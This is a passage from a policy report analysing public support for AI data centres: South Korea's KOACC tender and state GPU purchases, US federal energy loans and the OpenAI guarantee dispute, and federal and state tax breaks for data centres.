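Companies had other objections. A company with majority state ownership could be designated a public institution, which would restrict how its managers run it. In *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid*, an industry official told Bizhankook that the government could end up controlling operations. The quota for Korean chips would have made it harder to find customers for the centre, since most AI developers use Nvidia's chips and software. The quota might also have broken the WTO's ban on subsidies that require domestic goods,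 if KOACC had received cheap state loans on condition that it met the quota.

The third tender closed on 21 October 2025 with one bid, from a Samsung SDS consortium that included Naver, Kakao and the mobile carrier KT. These three companies and the other two mobile carriers had attended the briefing for the first tender but did not bid. The decision by Naver, Kakao and KT to join the third tender after sitting out the first is good evidence that private partners would not accept the original terms.

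However, the ministry changed almost everything at once, so it is impossible to tell which concession mattered most. South Korea was also changing government in mid-2025, and some companies wanted to wait for the new president's AI policy. Demand grew as well. At the groundbreaking, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that when the ministry first announced the project, people had doubted that AI data centres would be profitable, but that the mood had since completely reversed, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*.

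Samsung may also have bid to gain an early position at the site. The group plans to build 17 trillion won of AI data centres there, including the national centre, according to 한 (2026), in *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 'AI 수도' 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*. That position could be worth more to Samsung than its return on a 40-megawatt building.

### The larger concession was in tax

When the government reopened the tender in September 2025, it also added AI data centres to a list of national strategic technology facilities, which raised the tax credit for investing in them from 1–10% to 15–25%. A 15% credit on 100 billion won of investment cuts a company's tax bill by 15 billion won.

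If all of the centre's 2.5 trillion won qualified, a 15% credit would be worth 375 billion won, more than three times the state's equity. The real value is probably lower, because some of the spending may not qualify and a new company may not owe enough tax to use the credit straight away. But the credit helps any company that builds an AI data centre, so its total cost to the treasury could be far larger than the state's investment in KOACC. There appears to be no public estimate.

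The equity is probably not a subsidy, because private investors put in 71% of the money at the same time, well above the one-third share that the European Commission accepted in Amsterdam. The ministry also planned for the Korea Development Bank and the Industrial Bank of Korea to hold preferred shares, whose owners are normally paid before ordinary shareholders. KOACC benefits instead from the tax credit, any cheap loans and the government's promise to consider the centre first for its own AI projects.

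### What the public gets for its money

The ministry promised discounts and vouchers at the centre for universities, research institutes and small companies. When Kim Seon-min, an opposition member of the National Assembly, asked for the details in October 2026, the ministry refused to provide them, citing confidentiality clauses in its agreements with the consortium (김, *정부, 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 할인 기준·공공성 확보 장치 '비공개'*, 2026).

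It also withheld the size of KOACC's board, how many directors the public side can nominate and the penalties for missing policy targets. It has not decided how much of the capacity will go to public users. KOACC will consider this later, in light of technology and market conditions.

The ministry argued in its defence that KOACC is a private company, so parliamentary and state audits do not cover it, and that the state can protect the public interest by voting its shares. But the other shareholders can outvote the state, which owns 29%, unless the agreements give it a veto, and the agreements are secret. Under the January 2025 plan, the board could change the centre's policy goals only with the government's consent. The September version required only discussion and consultation with the board.

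Some loss of control was probably unavoidable after two failed tenders, and with a single bidder the ministry was in a weak position to bargain. But the discounts are the main benefit the public is supposed to receive, and publishing them would tell competitors little more than they could learn from the centre's price list.

### Buying chips for cloud companies

In October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that South Korea would add more than 260,000 of its chips, including over 50,000 for the government. Companies plan to add the other 210,000, with 60,000 for Naver and 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai.

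When Choi Hyung-doo, another opposition lawmaker, asked the ministry how firm these plans were, it replied that the companies had announced them individually and had signed no agreement with the government (한, 2026, *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야*). SK Telecom expects to start service in stages from 2029, and Hyundai has not settled its detailed plan. About 81% of the national total is therefore neither publicly financed nor covered by an agreement with the government.

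The government's own 50,000 chips are more certain, but the official count is generous. In October 2026 the ministry said it had "secured" about 35,000. It reached that figure by counting contracts and orders for about 32,000 chips and converting newer models that had not yet arrived into a larger number of B200s. Only 13,100 chips were in service, and another 8,500 were for a national supercomputer still under construction.

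| Budget | Sum | Chips | Sum per chip | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (supplementary) | 1.46 trillion won | 13,100 | 111 million won | In service by October 2026 |
| 2026 | 2.08 trillion won | 9,704 | 214 million won | Ordered; 2,608 delivered by 8 October |
| 2027 | 3.85 trillion won | About 10,000 | 385 million won | Proposed in September 2026 |

The ministry's agency for the IT industry, NIPA, manages the purchases. It pays Korean cloud companies to obtain the chips, install them in their data centres and run them. Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao won the 2025 contracts. Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group won the 2026 contracts, which they signed on 24 June.

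In the 2026 purchase, payments and deliveries lagged behind reported budget spending. By the end of August the ministry reported that it had executed 79.8% of the budget, or 1.66 trillion won. The cloud companies had received only 1.04 trillion won of this, as an advance payment in July, and NIPA still held the rest. By 8 October the companies had delivered 27% of the chips, and Samsung SDS had delivered none. The last chips are due in February 2027.

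The state pays half in advance, which helps the cloud companies to finance the chips but exposes the state to the risk of late delivery. The EU's gigafactory tender puts this risk on the builder, because public buyers pay nothing until the chips are running. The ministry says it will pay the second half by the end of 2026, after checking that the chips are installed. It has not explained how this will work for chips that arrive in 2027.

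### The rising price per chip

The sum per chip has more than tripled in two years. Some of the increase is for better hardware, since newer chips are more powerful. But 385 million won (about $260,000) per chip comes to roughly $19 million for a rack of 72 chips, about twice Foxconn's estimate of $9.1 million for a Vera Rubin rack.

According to 남 and 한 (2026), in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*, the contracts cover installation and operation as well as hardware, and the 2027 budget line includes the cost of renting other chips. This explains part of the gap, but a difference this large still warrants a published breakdown.

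The 3.85 trillion won is part of a proposed 9.42 trillion won for AI in the science ministry's 2027 budget, an 84% increase on 2026, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The government also wants to spend 250 billion won on a free AI service for the public, which would include renting about 2,000 B200s.

The National Assembly passed the national budget on 2 December 2026, with total spending 4.1 trillion won above the government's proposal, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). It is not yet clear whether the amount for chips changed, so it is best treated as proposed.

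### Who gets to use the chips

*정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026) reports that in 2027 the government will allocate 16,832 chips from the first two purchases. They will go to companies developing Korean foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), to national AI projects, and to researchers in industry, universities and institutes. Applicants must show that they have training data and enough staff. Elice is offering six weeks of free use and Samsung SDS two weeks while they test their new systems. The price users pay outside these trials is less clear.

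The two purchases total 22,804 chips, which leaves about 6,000 left over. The cloud companies presumably keep these for their own business in return for hosting the rest. At the purchase price, the leftover chips are worth more than 900 billion won, about eight times the state's equity in KOACC. Whether that is a fair exchange for buildings, electricity and staff or a large subsidy depends on what the companies would have charged for hosting alone.

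Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud benefit from both programmes. Samsung SDS is KOACC's largest shareholder and also a contractor for state-bought chips. If the ministry sends its own AI projects to the new centre, it will also become a customer of a company that its contractors own.

### Are the chips being used?

Average use of the roughly 10,000 chips the government allocated in 2026 rose from 26.8% in March to 51.5% in September. Those figures are average rates of use, not counts of chips in use, so Telecompaper's headline *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* is misleading. The ministry says it has assigned all the chips and that even skilled users reach only 50–60% use.

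By that standard, September was close to normal and the spring was poor. The 10,000 chips cost about 270 billion won a year at Epoch AI's ratio of yearly cost to purchase price, so each month at March's rate instead of 55% wasted about 6 billion won. The ministry responded in part by taking 2,232 chips that the foundation-model teams had not used before August and giving them to other researchers.

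The government also rents chips from private clouds under a separate, much smaller scheme, where usage is lower. In 2026, 350 of the scheme's 478 chips had usage rates below 50%, about the same proportion as in 2025. The ministry replied that usage varies by project and that it was still looking into the causes, but it did not explain how it calculates the rates.

From 2027, NIPA will reclaim chips if their use stays below 20% for two consecutive months and the user cannot justify it. This threshold is low, since average use was already above 20% in March, soon after the first users got access.

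A shortage of skilled staff may be a bigger problem than a shortage of chips. In a 2023 survey by the Software Policy & Research Institute, Korean AI companies rated a lack of staff as more serious (4.25 out of 5) than a lack of computing capacity (3.62). The survey is old for a fast-moving field, but its finding is consistent with the slow start in 2026. If the finding still holds, another 10,000 chips in 2027 could face the same delay unless the government also pays for people who can run them.

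### Earthquakes and dependence on Nvidia

Less than two weeks after construction began, a series of small earthquakes started near Haenam. The weather agency recorded 83 between 14 and 26 August 2026, the largest of magnitude 3.1, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 해남 잇단 지진에 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 괜찮나…"규모 7.0 견딘다*. KOACC said that the building is designed to withstand magnitude 7.0 and that the fault is small. Government seismologists thought a large earthquake unlikely, and a similar series in 2020 died down without one, so the risk to the project looks minor.

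Dependence on Nvidia is a more serious weakness. In autumn 2026, amid uncertainty over Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive and his possible return, NIPA asked the company whether it would still deliver. NIPA's head, Park Yun-kyu, said Nvidia had confirmed that the purchases under the 2026 and 2027 budgets would go ahead. NIPA was right to ask, but few public programmes of this size need reassurance about a change of management at one foreign supplier.

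Bae told industry representatives in August that a data centre needs more than racks of foreign chips, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "GPU만 꽂는 데이터센터 안돼...국산 NPU 실증·글로벌 진출 지원*. The ministry has signed a cooperation memorandum with Nvidia's rival AMD, and KOACC will set aside areas to test Korean chips and run those that prove reliable. The government will also run some of the AI tools civil servants use on Korean chips and compare their cost and performance with those of its existing systems, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*.

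So far, Korean chips are a very small part of what the state supports. A separate scheme allocated 201 of them in 2025, but only 26 had got as far as running a working AI service. The ministry dropped the 50% quota to attract a bidder, and its 2027 proposal specifies Vera Rubin-class chips. Without a binding target, how many Korean chips the centre uses will depend mainly on demand from KOACC's customers.

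## Federal loans and the dispute over a federal guarantee in the United States

In the United States, federal credit supports data centres mostly through low-interest loans to the utilities that supply their electricity. Data centre owners raise their own money for buildings and chips. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief seemed to ask the government to guarantee the debt used to buy chips, starting a dispute that was still going on a year later.

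### How the Energy Department lends

The main federal lender is the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Dominance Financing, known until 2025 as the Loan Programs Office. It makes its largest loans under Section 1706, a programme Congress created in 2022 to replace old energy infrastructure or make working plants cleaner. In 2025 Congress dropped the emissions criteria and made fossil fuels eligible, according to Latitude Media, an energy news outlet.

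Jeffrey McClure, an adviser to the office, described its loan terms at an oil and gas conference in August 2026. The office lends up to 80% of a project's cost for 30 years, at three-eighths of a percentage point above the yield on Treasury bonds (Egan, 2026, *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects Favored by Trump*). The loans are senior and secured, so the office is first in line for repayment and can claim the borrower's assets if the borrower defaults.

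McClure named six industries the office lends to, including utilities, transmission and nuclear energy, but not data centres. A developer therefore cannot expect one of these loans for its buildings and chips, but a utility can get one for the gas plant or power line that serves them.

| Borrower | Sum | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5 billion | Gas plants, nuclear upgrades, batteries, power lines | Signed in February 2026 |
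| AEP Texas | Up to $3.26 billion | Power lines | Signed in July 2026 |
| AEP, in five other states | $1.6 billion | Power lines | Signed in October 2025 |
| Constellation | $1 billion | Restart of a Pennsylvania reactor | Signed in November 2025 |
| Westinghouse and partners | $17.5 billion | Parts for ten reactors | Conditional since June 2026 |

It is unclear how much of the signed loans the borrowers have drawn. McClure's total of about $100 billion for the office's first year is far above the sum of these deals, so it probably includes conditional offers or revised versions of older loans.

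The Georgia and Alabama package began under President Biden as an application for around $20 billion that included solar projects. A former official told Latitude Media that Southern Company, which owns both utilities, asked the office to put the deal "on ice" after the 2024 election so that nobody would associate it with the outgoing administration. The main addition since then is five gigawatts of new gas plants. The department says the package will "build or upgrade" more than 16 gigawatts, but six of those come from nuclear upgrades and licence renewals, and much of that nuclear capacity presumably exists already.

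AEP Texas will spend its loan on about 100 transmission projects covering some 2,800 miles, according to Power Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*. Data centres are one source of the new demand for electricity, along with factories and the oil and gas fields of the Permian Basin.

The reactor loans are much further from producing electricity. Each of up to five loans would pay for the parts of two large reactors that take years to manufacture. Westinghouse and a partner utility must first put in $500 million each, according to the Department of Energy (2026). That is $1 billion of equity for every $3.5 billion of federal debt, just inside the 80% limit. The department must still settle technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before it lends anything. The aim is only to have the ten reactors under construction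 by 2030, so they will not power the data centres that companies plan to open in 2028.

By July 2026 the office had also cancelled or was cancelling almost $30 billion of loans and commitments from the Biden administration, and it was revising another $53 billion. The cancellations include a guarantee of nearly $5 billion for a transmission line that would have carried 5,000 megawatts of mostly renewable power from Kansas to the Midwest. Counting only the new loans therefore overstates how much federal lending has added to the power supply.

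### Who gains from the Georgia and Alabama loans?

The Department of Energy says its $26.5 billion loan package to Southern will save customers more than $7 billion (*Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History*, 2026). It does not show the calculation, but it says the loans will cut the company's interest bill by over $300 million a year once Southern has received all the money. That is about 1.1% of the sum lent, so the department seems to assume that Southern would otherwise have borrowed at an interest rate about 1.1 percentage points higher.

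This is enough to roughly reproduce the $7 billion. If Southern repaid the loans over 30 years in equal yearly payments, at 5.5% interest instead of 6.6%, it would pay about $230 million less each year, or $6.8 billion less in total. The $7 billion is therefore probably the saving over the life of the loans, counting a dollar saved in 2055 the same as a dollar saved now. The present value of that saving is about $3 billion, which is also the loans' grant equivalent.

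Even that may be too high. The Californian utility PG&E expected to save more than $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percentage points, on a very similar $15 billion guarantee. At that rate, Southern would save about $180 million a year. The department's estimates for different borrowers are also hard to reconcile. It claims customers will save about 21 cents for each dollar lent to AEP Texas, 26 cents for Southern, and more than 40 cents for DTE Gas, a Michigan gas utility.

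The AEP Texas loan should save customers $685 million over 30 years. The utility has more than a million customers, so the average saving would be less than $23 a year.

It is also unclear when customers in Georgia and Alabama will benefit. Regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs, including interest, so cheaper debt should eventually lower bills. But regulators had already frozen rates until 2027 in Alabama and 2028 in Georgia. Until the freezes end, lower interest will help Southern cover its other rising costs, and customers will depend on regulators to pass on the rest of the savings.

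Electricity customers have to cover most of the repayments for the new plants, because the cheaper federal loan reduces them by only about a tenth. Even at the federal interest rate, repaying $26.5 billion would cost about $1.8 billion a year. Southern plans to spend $81 billion between 2025 and 2029, and possible new customers with very large demand, many of them data centres, could need a total of 75 gigawatts.

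Households will gain from the loans if the data centres open and pay the full cost of their service. But if Southern builds for data centres that never open, or that close after a few years, its remaining customers could have to pay for plants they do not need. The regulators who froze rates were worried about this risk.

The administration's answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies supply or buy their own new power, pay for the grid upgrades they need and negotiate separate electricity rates, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*. These are the right terms, but they protect households only once utilities and regulators have written them into contracts that still bind a data centre if it leaves early. Latitude Media describes the loans as protecting customers from "a portion of the costs", which is more accurate than the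 department's description.

Data centres also benefit. The former loan official explained that it hardly matters which project a loan funds, because the utility blends the lower interest into its overall costs. If data centres bought a quarter of the two utilities' power at ordinary rates, they would receive a quarter of the benefit, or less than $60 million a year in total. A single one-gigawatt site has an electricity bill of almost $600 million, so the loans are a very weak subsidy to AI. The department did not mention data centres when it announced the package in February, but its web page on powering AI now lists the package as an achievement.

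Taxpayers bear the risk of default because the Treasury makes the loan and the Energy Department guarantees it. The extra three-eighths of a percentage point in interest brings in about $100 million a year on $26.5 billion. That is probably enough to cover the risk of lending to a regulated monopoly whose customers cannot switch suppliers, but it would be far too little for a new AI company.

### Federal land and Japanese money in Ohio

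The government also provides support in kind by offering land. In 2025 it published a list of 16 federal sites where it might invite technology companies to build, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The largest plan is for Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In March 2026 the Energy Department said it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for a ten-gigawatt campus.

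SB Energy has promised to pay for a faster clean-up of the contaminated site and for $4.2 billion of power lines that it will build with the utility AEP Ohio, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026). The rent does not appear to be public. The clean-up could be worth more than the rent to the government, which would otherwise have to pay for the clean-up itself.

Most of the power is due to come from 9.2 gigawatts of new gas plants, with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding. The funding is part of the $550 billion that Japan agreed to invest in the United States under a trade deal. SB Energy has separately announced a $33 billion investment in gas plants at the site, which is presumably the same money.

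Japan may be paying for the plants, but American officials control who gets the electricity. According to the Wall Street Journal report *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in the choice, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all shown interest. This control could be worth more than the land. At Epoch AI's estimate of electricity costs, power for eight gigawatts of data centres would cost almost $5 billion a year, so a 10% discount to the market price would save nearly $500 million a year. An auction would have shown what the power was worth, but the report describes private conversations with a cabinet secretary.

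In August 2026 OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on about eight gigawatts of the campus. SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, will draw power mainly from the existing grid. The first phase of the government's flagship site may therefore use neither federal land nor Japanese-funded power.

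The department has chosen four other sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and plans to invite developers to each.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI asked for federal help with financing well before the dispute. In May 2025 it told the Energy Department that the government should offer newer companies "fast-to-access low-interest loans" and "purchase guarantees to anchor revenue streams" (Park (2025)). It also suggested an "AI Supercomputer loan facility" that would pool money from several agencies. The proposals covered sites "both on and off federal lands".

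In a more careful letter to the White House on 27 October, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI servers and data centres. He also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees, but for manufacturers, especially those making grid equipment such as transformers.

At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that a government guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against the same equity, according to the local broadcaster KION. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied, "Exactly."

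Friar withdrew the remark that night. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*).

The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* reports that Sacks did want to make permits and power generation easier.

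Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). He called help for a domestic supply chain "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI, as PYMNTS reported, and suggested that the government could build a national reserve of computing power.

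The October letter fits Altman's distinction fairly well, apart from the tax credit, but the May letter does not. In it, six months before Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees, the company asked for cheap loans and guaranteed purchases for AI data centres. As a newer company, OpenAI would have been an obvious beneficiary. Friar's remark may have been clumsy, but it was close to what OpenAI had already written.

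Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the White House on 18 November to ask whether anyone there was planning a backstop (Senate Banking Committee (2025)). Her letter overstated OpenAI's request, describing the company as seeking guarantees under the Defense Production Act that could support its data centres, although the October letter had requested that assistance for manufacturers. Sacks had still not replied when she wrote to Altman in January 2026.

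The federal government does not appear to have issued a guarantee for an AI data centre since then. But Sacks had ruled out only a bailout, and three months later the government signed the $26.5 billion loan to Southern.

Critics have since applied the word "bailout" to other policies. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, object to a bill they consider full of giveaways to the AI industry. Faster permits can be very valuable to a developer, but a measure that only speeds them up gives developers no public money and shifts no risk to taxpayers, so calling it a bailout is an exaggeration.

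### The argument about moral hazard

The argument against a federal guarantee has three premises: it lowers borrowing costs, it moves losses to taxpayers, and companies that expect one will borrow too much. The third is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear the losses.

Few people dispute that a federal guarantee lowers borrowing costs. Lenders to the El Paso campus wanted 2.875 percentage points above the Treasury yield, even with Meta's guarantee. At the Energy Department's spread of 0.375 points, the same $12.5 billion of debt would cost about $310 million less a year.

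Friar's other point, that a guarantee would let companies borrow more, may be more important. If lenders will fund 60% of a project, a company with $1 billion of its own can build a $2.5 billion data centre. If a guarantee persuades them to fund 90%, the company can build a $10 billion data centre with the same $1 billion.

Supporters can reply that the government could charge a fee for the risk. A fee that covered the expected losses would remove most of the subsidy. But it would be hard to set, because there is little history of large AI data centres failing and no one knows how much a data centre's chips would sell for after five years. Companies that thought the fee was too high would not apply, so the government would end up guaranteeing those that thought it was low for the risk involved.

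Suppose a $10 billion data centre is financed with $1 billion from its owners and $9 billion in federally guaranteed debt. If the project fails and its assets sell for $4 billion, the owners lose their $1 billion and taxpayers pay the remaining $5 billion of debt. If it succeeds, the owners keep the profit. Warren (2026) calls this "privatizing profits and socializing losses" in her letter to Altman.

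A government can reduce taxpayers' losses by requiring owners to risk more of their own money. Under the Energy Department's 80% rule, the owners in this example would lose $2 billion and taxpayers $4 billion, so taxpayers would still bear two-thirds of the loss.

Sacks replies that no rescue would be needed, because competitors would replace a company that failed. This is convincing if only OpenAI fails, as a rival could then lease its data centres cheaply. It is much less convincing if OpenAI fails because demand for AI is lower than expected, since its rivals would be in trouble too. The losses would also spread beyond AI developers. Warren cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's partners, including Oracle and CoreWeave, had taken on almost $100 billion of debt to build for it.

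The third premise is the hardest to test. Warren suggested in November 2025 that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to step in. In January she pointed out that OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its annualised revenue was $20 billion.

She calculated a gap of up to $300 billion between those commitments and OpenAI's projected revenue from 2028 to 2033. She left out about $90 billion of revenue expected in 2026 and 2027, which would narrow the gap. But she also assumed OpenAI could spend all its revenue on computing capacity, although it has salaries and other costs to pay, so the true gap could easily be larger.

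These numbers show that OpenAI was taking an enormous risk, but not why, since a company that believed its own forecasts would make the same commitments as one that expected a rescue.

The behaviour of lenders is better evidence. If they expected the government to rescue OpenAI, they would lend to its data centres cheaply without asking for further protection. But in July 2026, Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion for the Ohio campus, because OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating and the developer would have had to borrow on worse terms without one. Lenders evidently wanted a guarantee from a solvent company and put little value on an implicit one from the federal government.

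Nvidia's final commitment in August was under $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*) and covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). The original plan worked out at $25 billion per gigawatt, and the final one at up to $28 billion. Nvidia reduced the size of the project it was backing but probably not the protection per gigawatt, although headlines called the change a retreat.

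The Nvidia deal weakens the case for a federal guarantee, because it shows that a private company will provide one when it has enough to gain. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that critics call the arrangement circular, since Nvidia is supporting a customer that will fill the site with Nvidia's hardware. The deal also creates a new danger, because if demand for AI collapsed, Nvidia would lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantee at the same time. The government might find it harder to let Nvidia fail than to let OpenAI fail.

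This is why a statement like Sacks's does not guarantee that the government will refuse a bailout. Ruling one out is easy in good times, and different officials may have to decide in a crisis. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, Sherer therefore urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing one.

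The government could decide in advance how to keep essential services running while shareholders and lenders took their losses. This would be more useful than another promise because it would give lenders a reason to be careful now.

### Federal shares in AI companies

Another response to private profits and public losses is to give the public some of the profits. In June 2026 President Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies, which he said would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). A few days later the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a public fund, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The idea was still only a proposal at the start of November.

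The government already owns shares in companies further up the supply chain. It took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and has invested in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. Those stakes may eventually improve the supply of American chips and components, but they do not pay for data centres.

Donated shares would not pay for data centres either, because the companies would receive no cash for them. The donation would be closer to a tax paid in shares. The shares would also be poor compensation for a guarantee. If an AI company failed and the government had to repay its lenders, the government's 5% of that company would be worth nothing. The shares would protect taxpayers only if the government had sold some of them in good years or was earning enough from other companies.

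Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, argues from the political right that government stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. They could also worsen moral hazard, because lenders would know that a government owning part of every leading AI company would lose money whenever one of them failed.

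## Tax relief for data centres in the United States

American data centres probably get more public support through tax relief than in any other way. Georgia, Virginia and Texas alone give up more than $5 billion a year in sales tax, whereas the federal loans to Southern are worth about $3 billion over 30 years. The federal government also lets companies in every industry deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit sooner.

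### Deducting a server in one year

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they start using it. An earlier version of this deduction, known as bonus depreciation, had been shrinking since the end of 2022. The new version is permanent and covers equipment acquired after 19 January 2025.

Suppose a profitable company buys a $100 server and pays federal tax at 21%. If it had to deduct the cost equally over five years, it would save $4.20 in tax each year, or $21 in total. Under the new rule it saves the whole $21 in the first year, but has nothing left to deduct in the next four. The company pays the same total tax, but pays some of it later.

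If the company's cost of capital is 7%, getting the $21 early is worth about $2.60. The rule's grant equivalent for this server is lower than that, because the ordinary rules already allow larger deductions in the early years. On $100 billion of servers, the company's first-year tax bill would fall by an extra $16.8 billion, but the grant equivalent would be at most $2.6 billion. A company that buys more servers every year can keep postponing the higher bills.

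A company with no taxable profit gains little at first, because it has no tax to reduce. It can carry unused deductions forward, but if its first profit comes in year five, it will have built up the same $100 of deductions under either rule. The rule therefore favours Meta over a loss-making AI developer, unless the developer rents its servers from a profitable company that passes on some of the saving.

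The deduction also applies outside AI. Quartz reports that the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, which represent companies across the economy, lobbied hard for it. The drug company Johnson & Johnson welcomes the deduction in the White House's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Is Igniting an American Business Boom* (2025).

The research firm Zion estimated that the law's main business tax changes would save 369 large companies $148 billion in cash taxes, mostly for 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Cash Windfall From Trump's Tax Law Is Starting to Show Up*. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft accounted for 38% of this, or about $56 billion. The estimate covers three tax changes, only one of which is the deduction for equipment.

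Tax bills fell sharply, according to company accounts. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, calculated that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla paid about $15 billion in federal income tax on $315 billion of US profit in 2025. That is a rate of 4.9%, and $51 billion less than they would have paid at the full 21% rate. But Wamhoff and Gardner acknowledge in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that some of the tax breaks the companies used are older than the 2025 law. Meta told investors to expect "significant cash tax savings" from the law but would not say how much, according to the think tank ITEP, which published both analyses.

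The savings are probably larger in 2026, since the four hyperscalers planned to spend about three-quarters more than in 2025. If their spending levels off, they will have fewer new deductions to offset the tax they have postponed, and their tax bills will rise.

### What the states exempt

Thirty-eight states have some form of sales-tax break specifically for data centres, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026).

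Texas exempts qualifying data centres from its 6.25% state sales tax on items including servers, storage, software, cooling systems, generators and electricity, according to the Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*. Virginia exempts servers, chillers and generators, but not general building improvements or software sold separately. Most states do not exempt electricity, according to Warner and Thornton (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight.

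At Foxconn's price, a one-gigawatt data centre in Texas would avoid about $2 billion in state tax on its first set of servers. The exemption on its electricity would save less than $40 million a year.

The exemption also covers replacement servers. Large projects in Texas keep it for 20 years, long enough to buy four sets of servers if each lasts six years. At today's prices, the state would give up about $8 billion in tax on a single site. A state that attracts a new data centre every year therefore forgoes tax on the new site's servers and on replacements at older sites.

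To qualify as a large project in Texas, a data centre must have at least 250,000 square feet of space, create 40 jobs and invest $500 million within five years. Smaller sites must create 20 jobs and invest $200 million. Lawmakers set these minimums in 2013 and 2015, and they are now very low. At Foxconn's price, $500 million buys about 11 megawatts of capacity, so a one-gigawatt project could meet the investment requirement with about 1% of its budget.

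Companies get the exemption immediately but have five years to meet the conditions. By July 2026 the comptroller's office had audited only 20 of 138 qualified data centres and found six in breach, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). At least four of the six had created too few jobs. Companies that break the conditions have to repay the tax with interest and penalties, but the state may not discover the breach for years.

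The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) defends the exemptions as normal tax policy. This defence has some merit, because a sales tax is meant to fall on final consumers, and taxing a company's equipment as well can tax the same product twice. But the same reasoning would justify exempting every company's equipment, and Texas exempts hyperscalers while still taxing a business with a small server room. The exemption is therefore a subsidy in the ordinary sense, and it also appears specific under the WTO test.

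### What the exemptions cost

| State | Latest yearly cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion, projected for fiscal 2026 | Probably state and local tax |
| Virginia | $1.94 billion, reported for fiscal 2025 | State and local tax |
| Texas | At least $1.3 billion, projected for fiscal 2026 | State tax |

The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) says data centre operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases, up from $21.7 billion a year earlier. It also says officials did not independently check the data.

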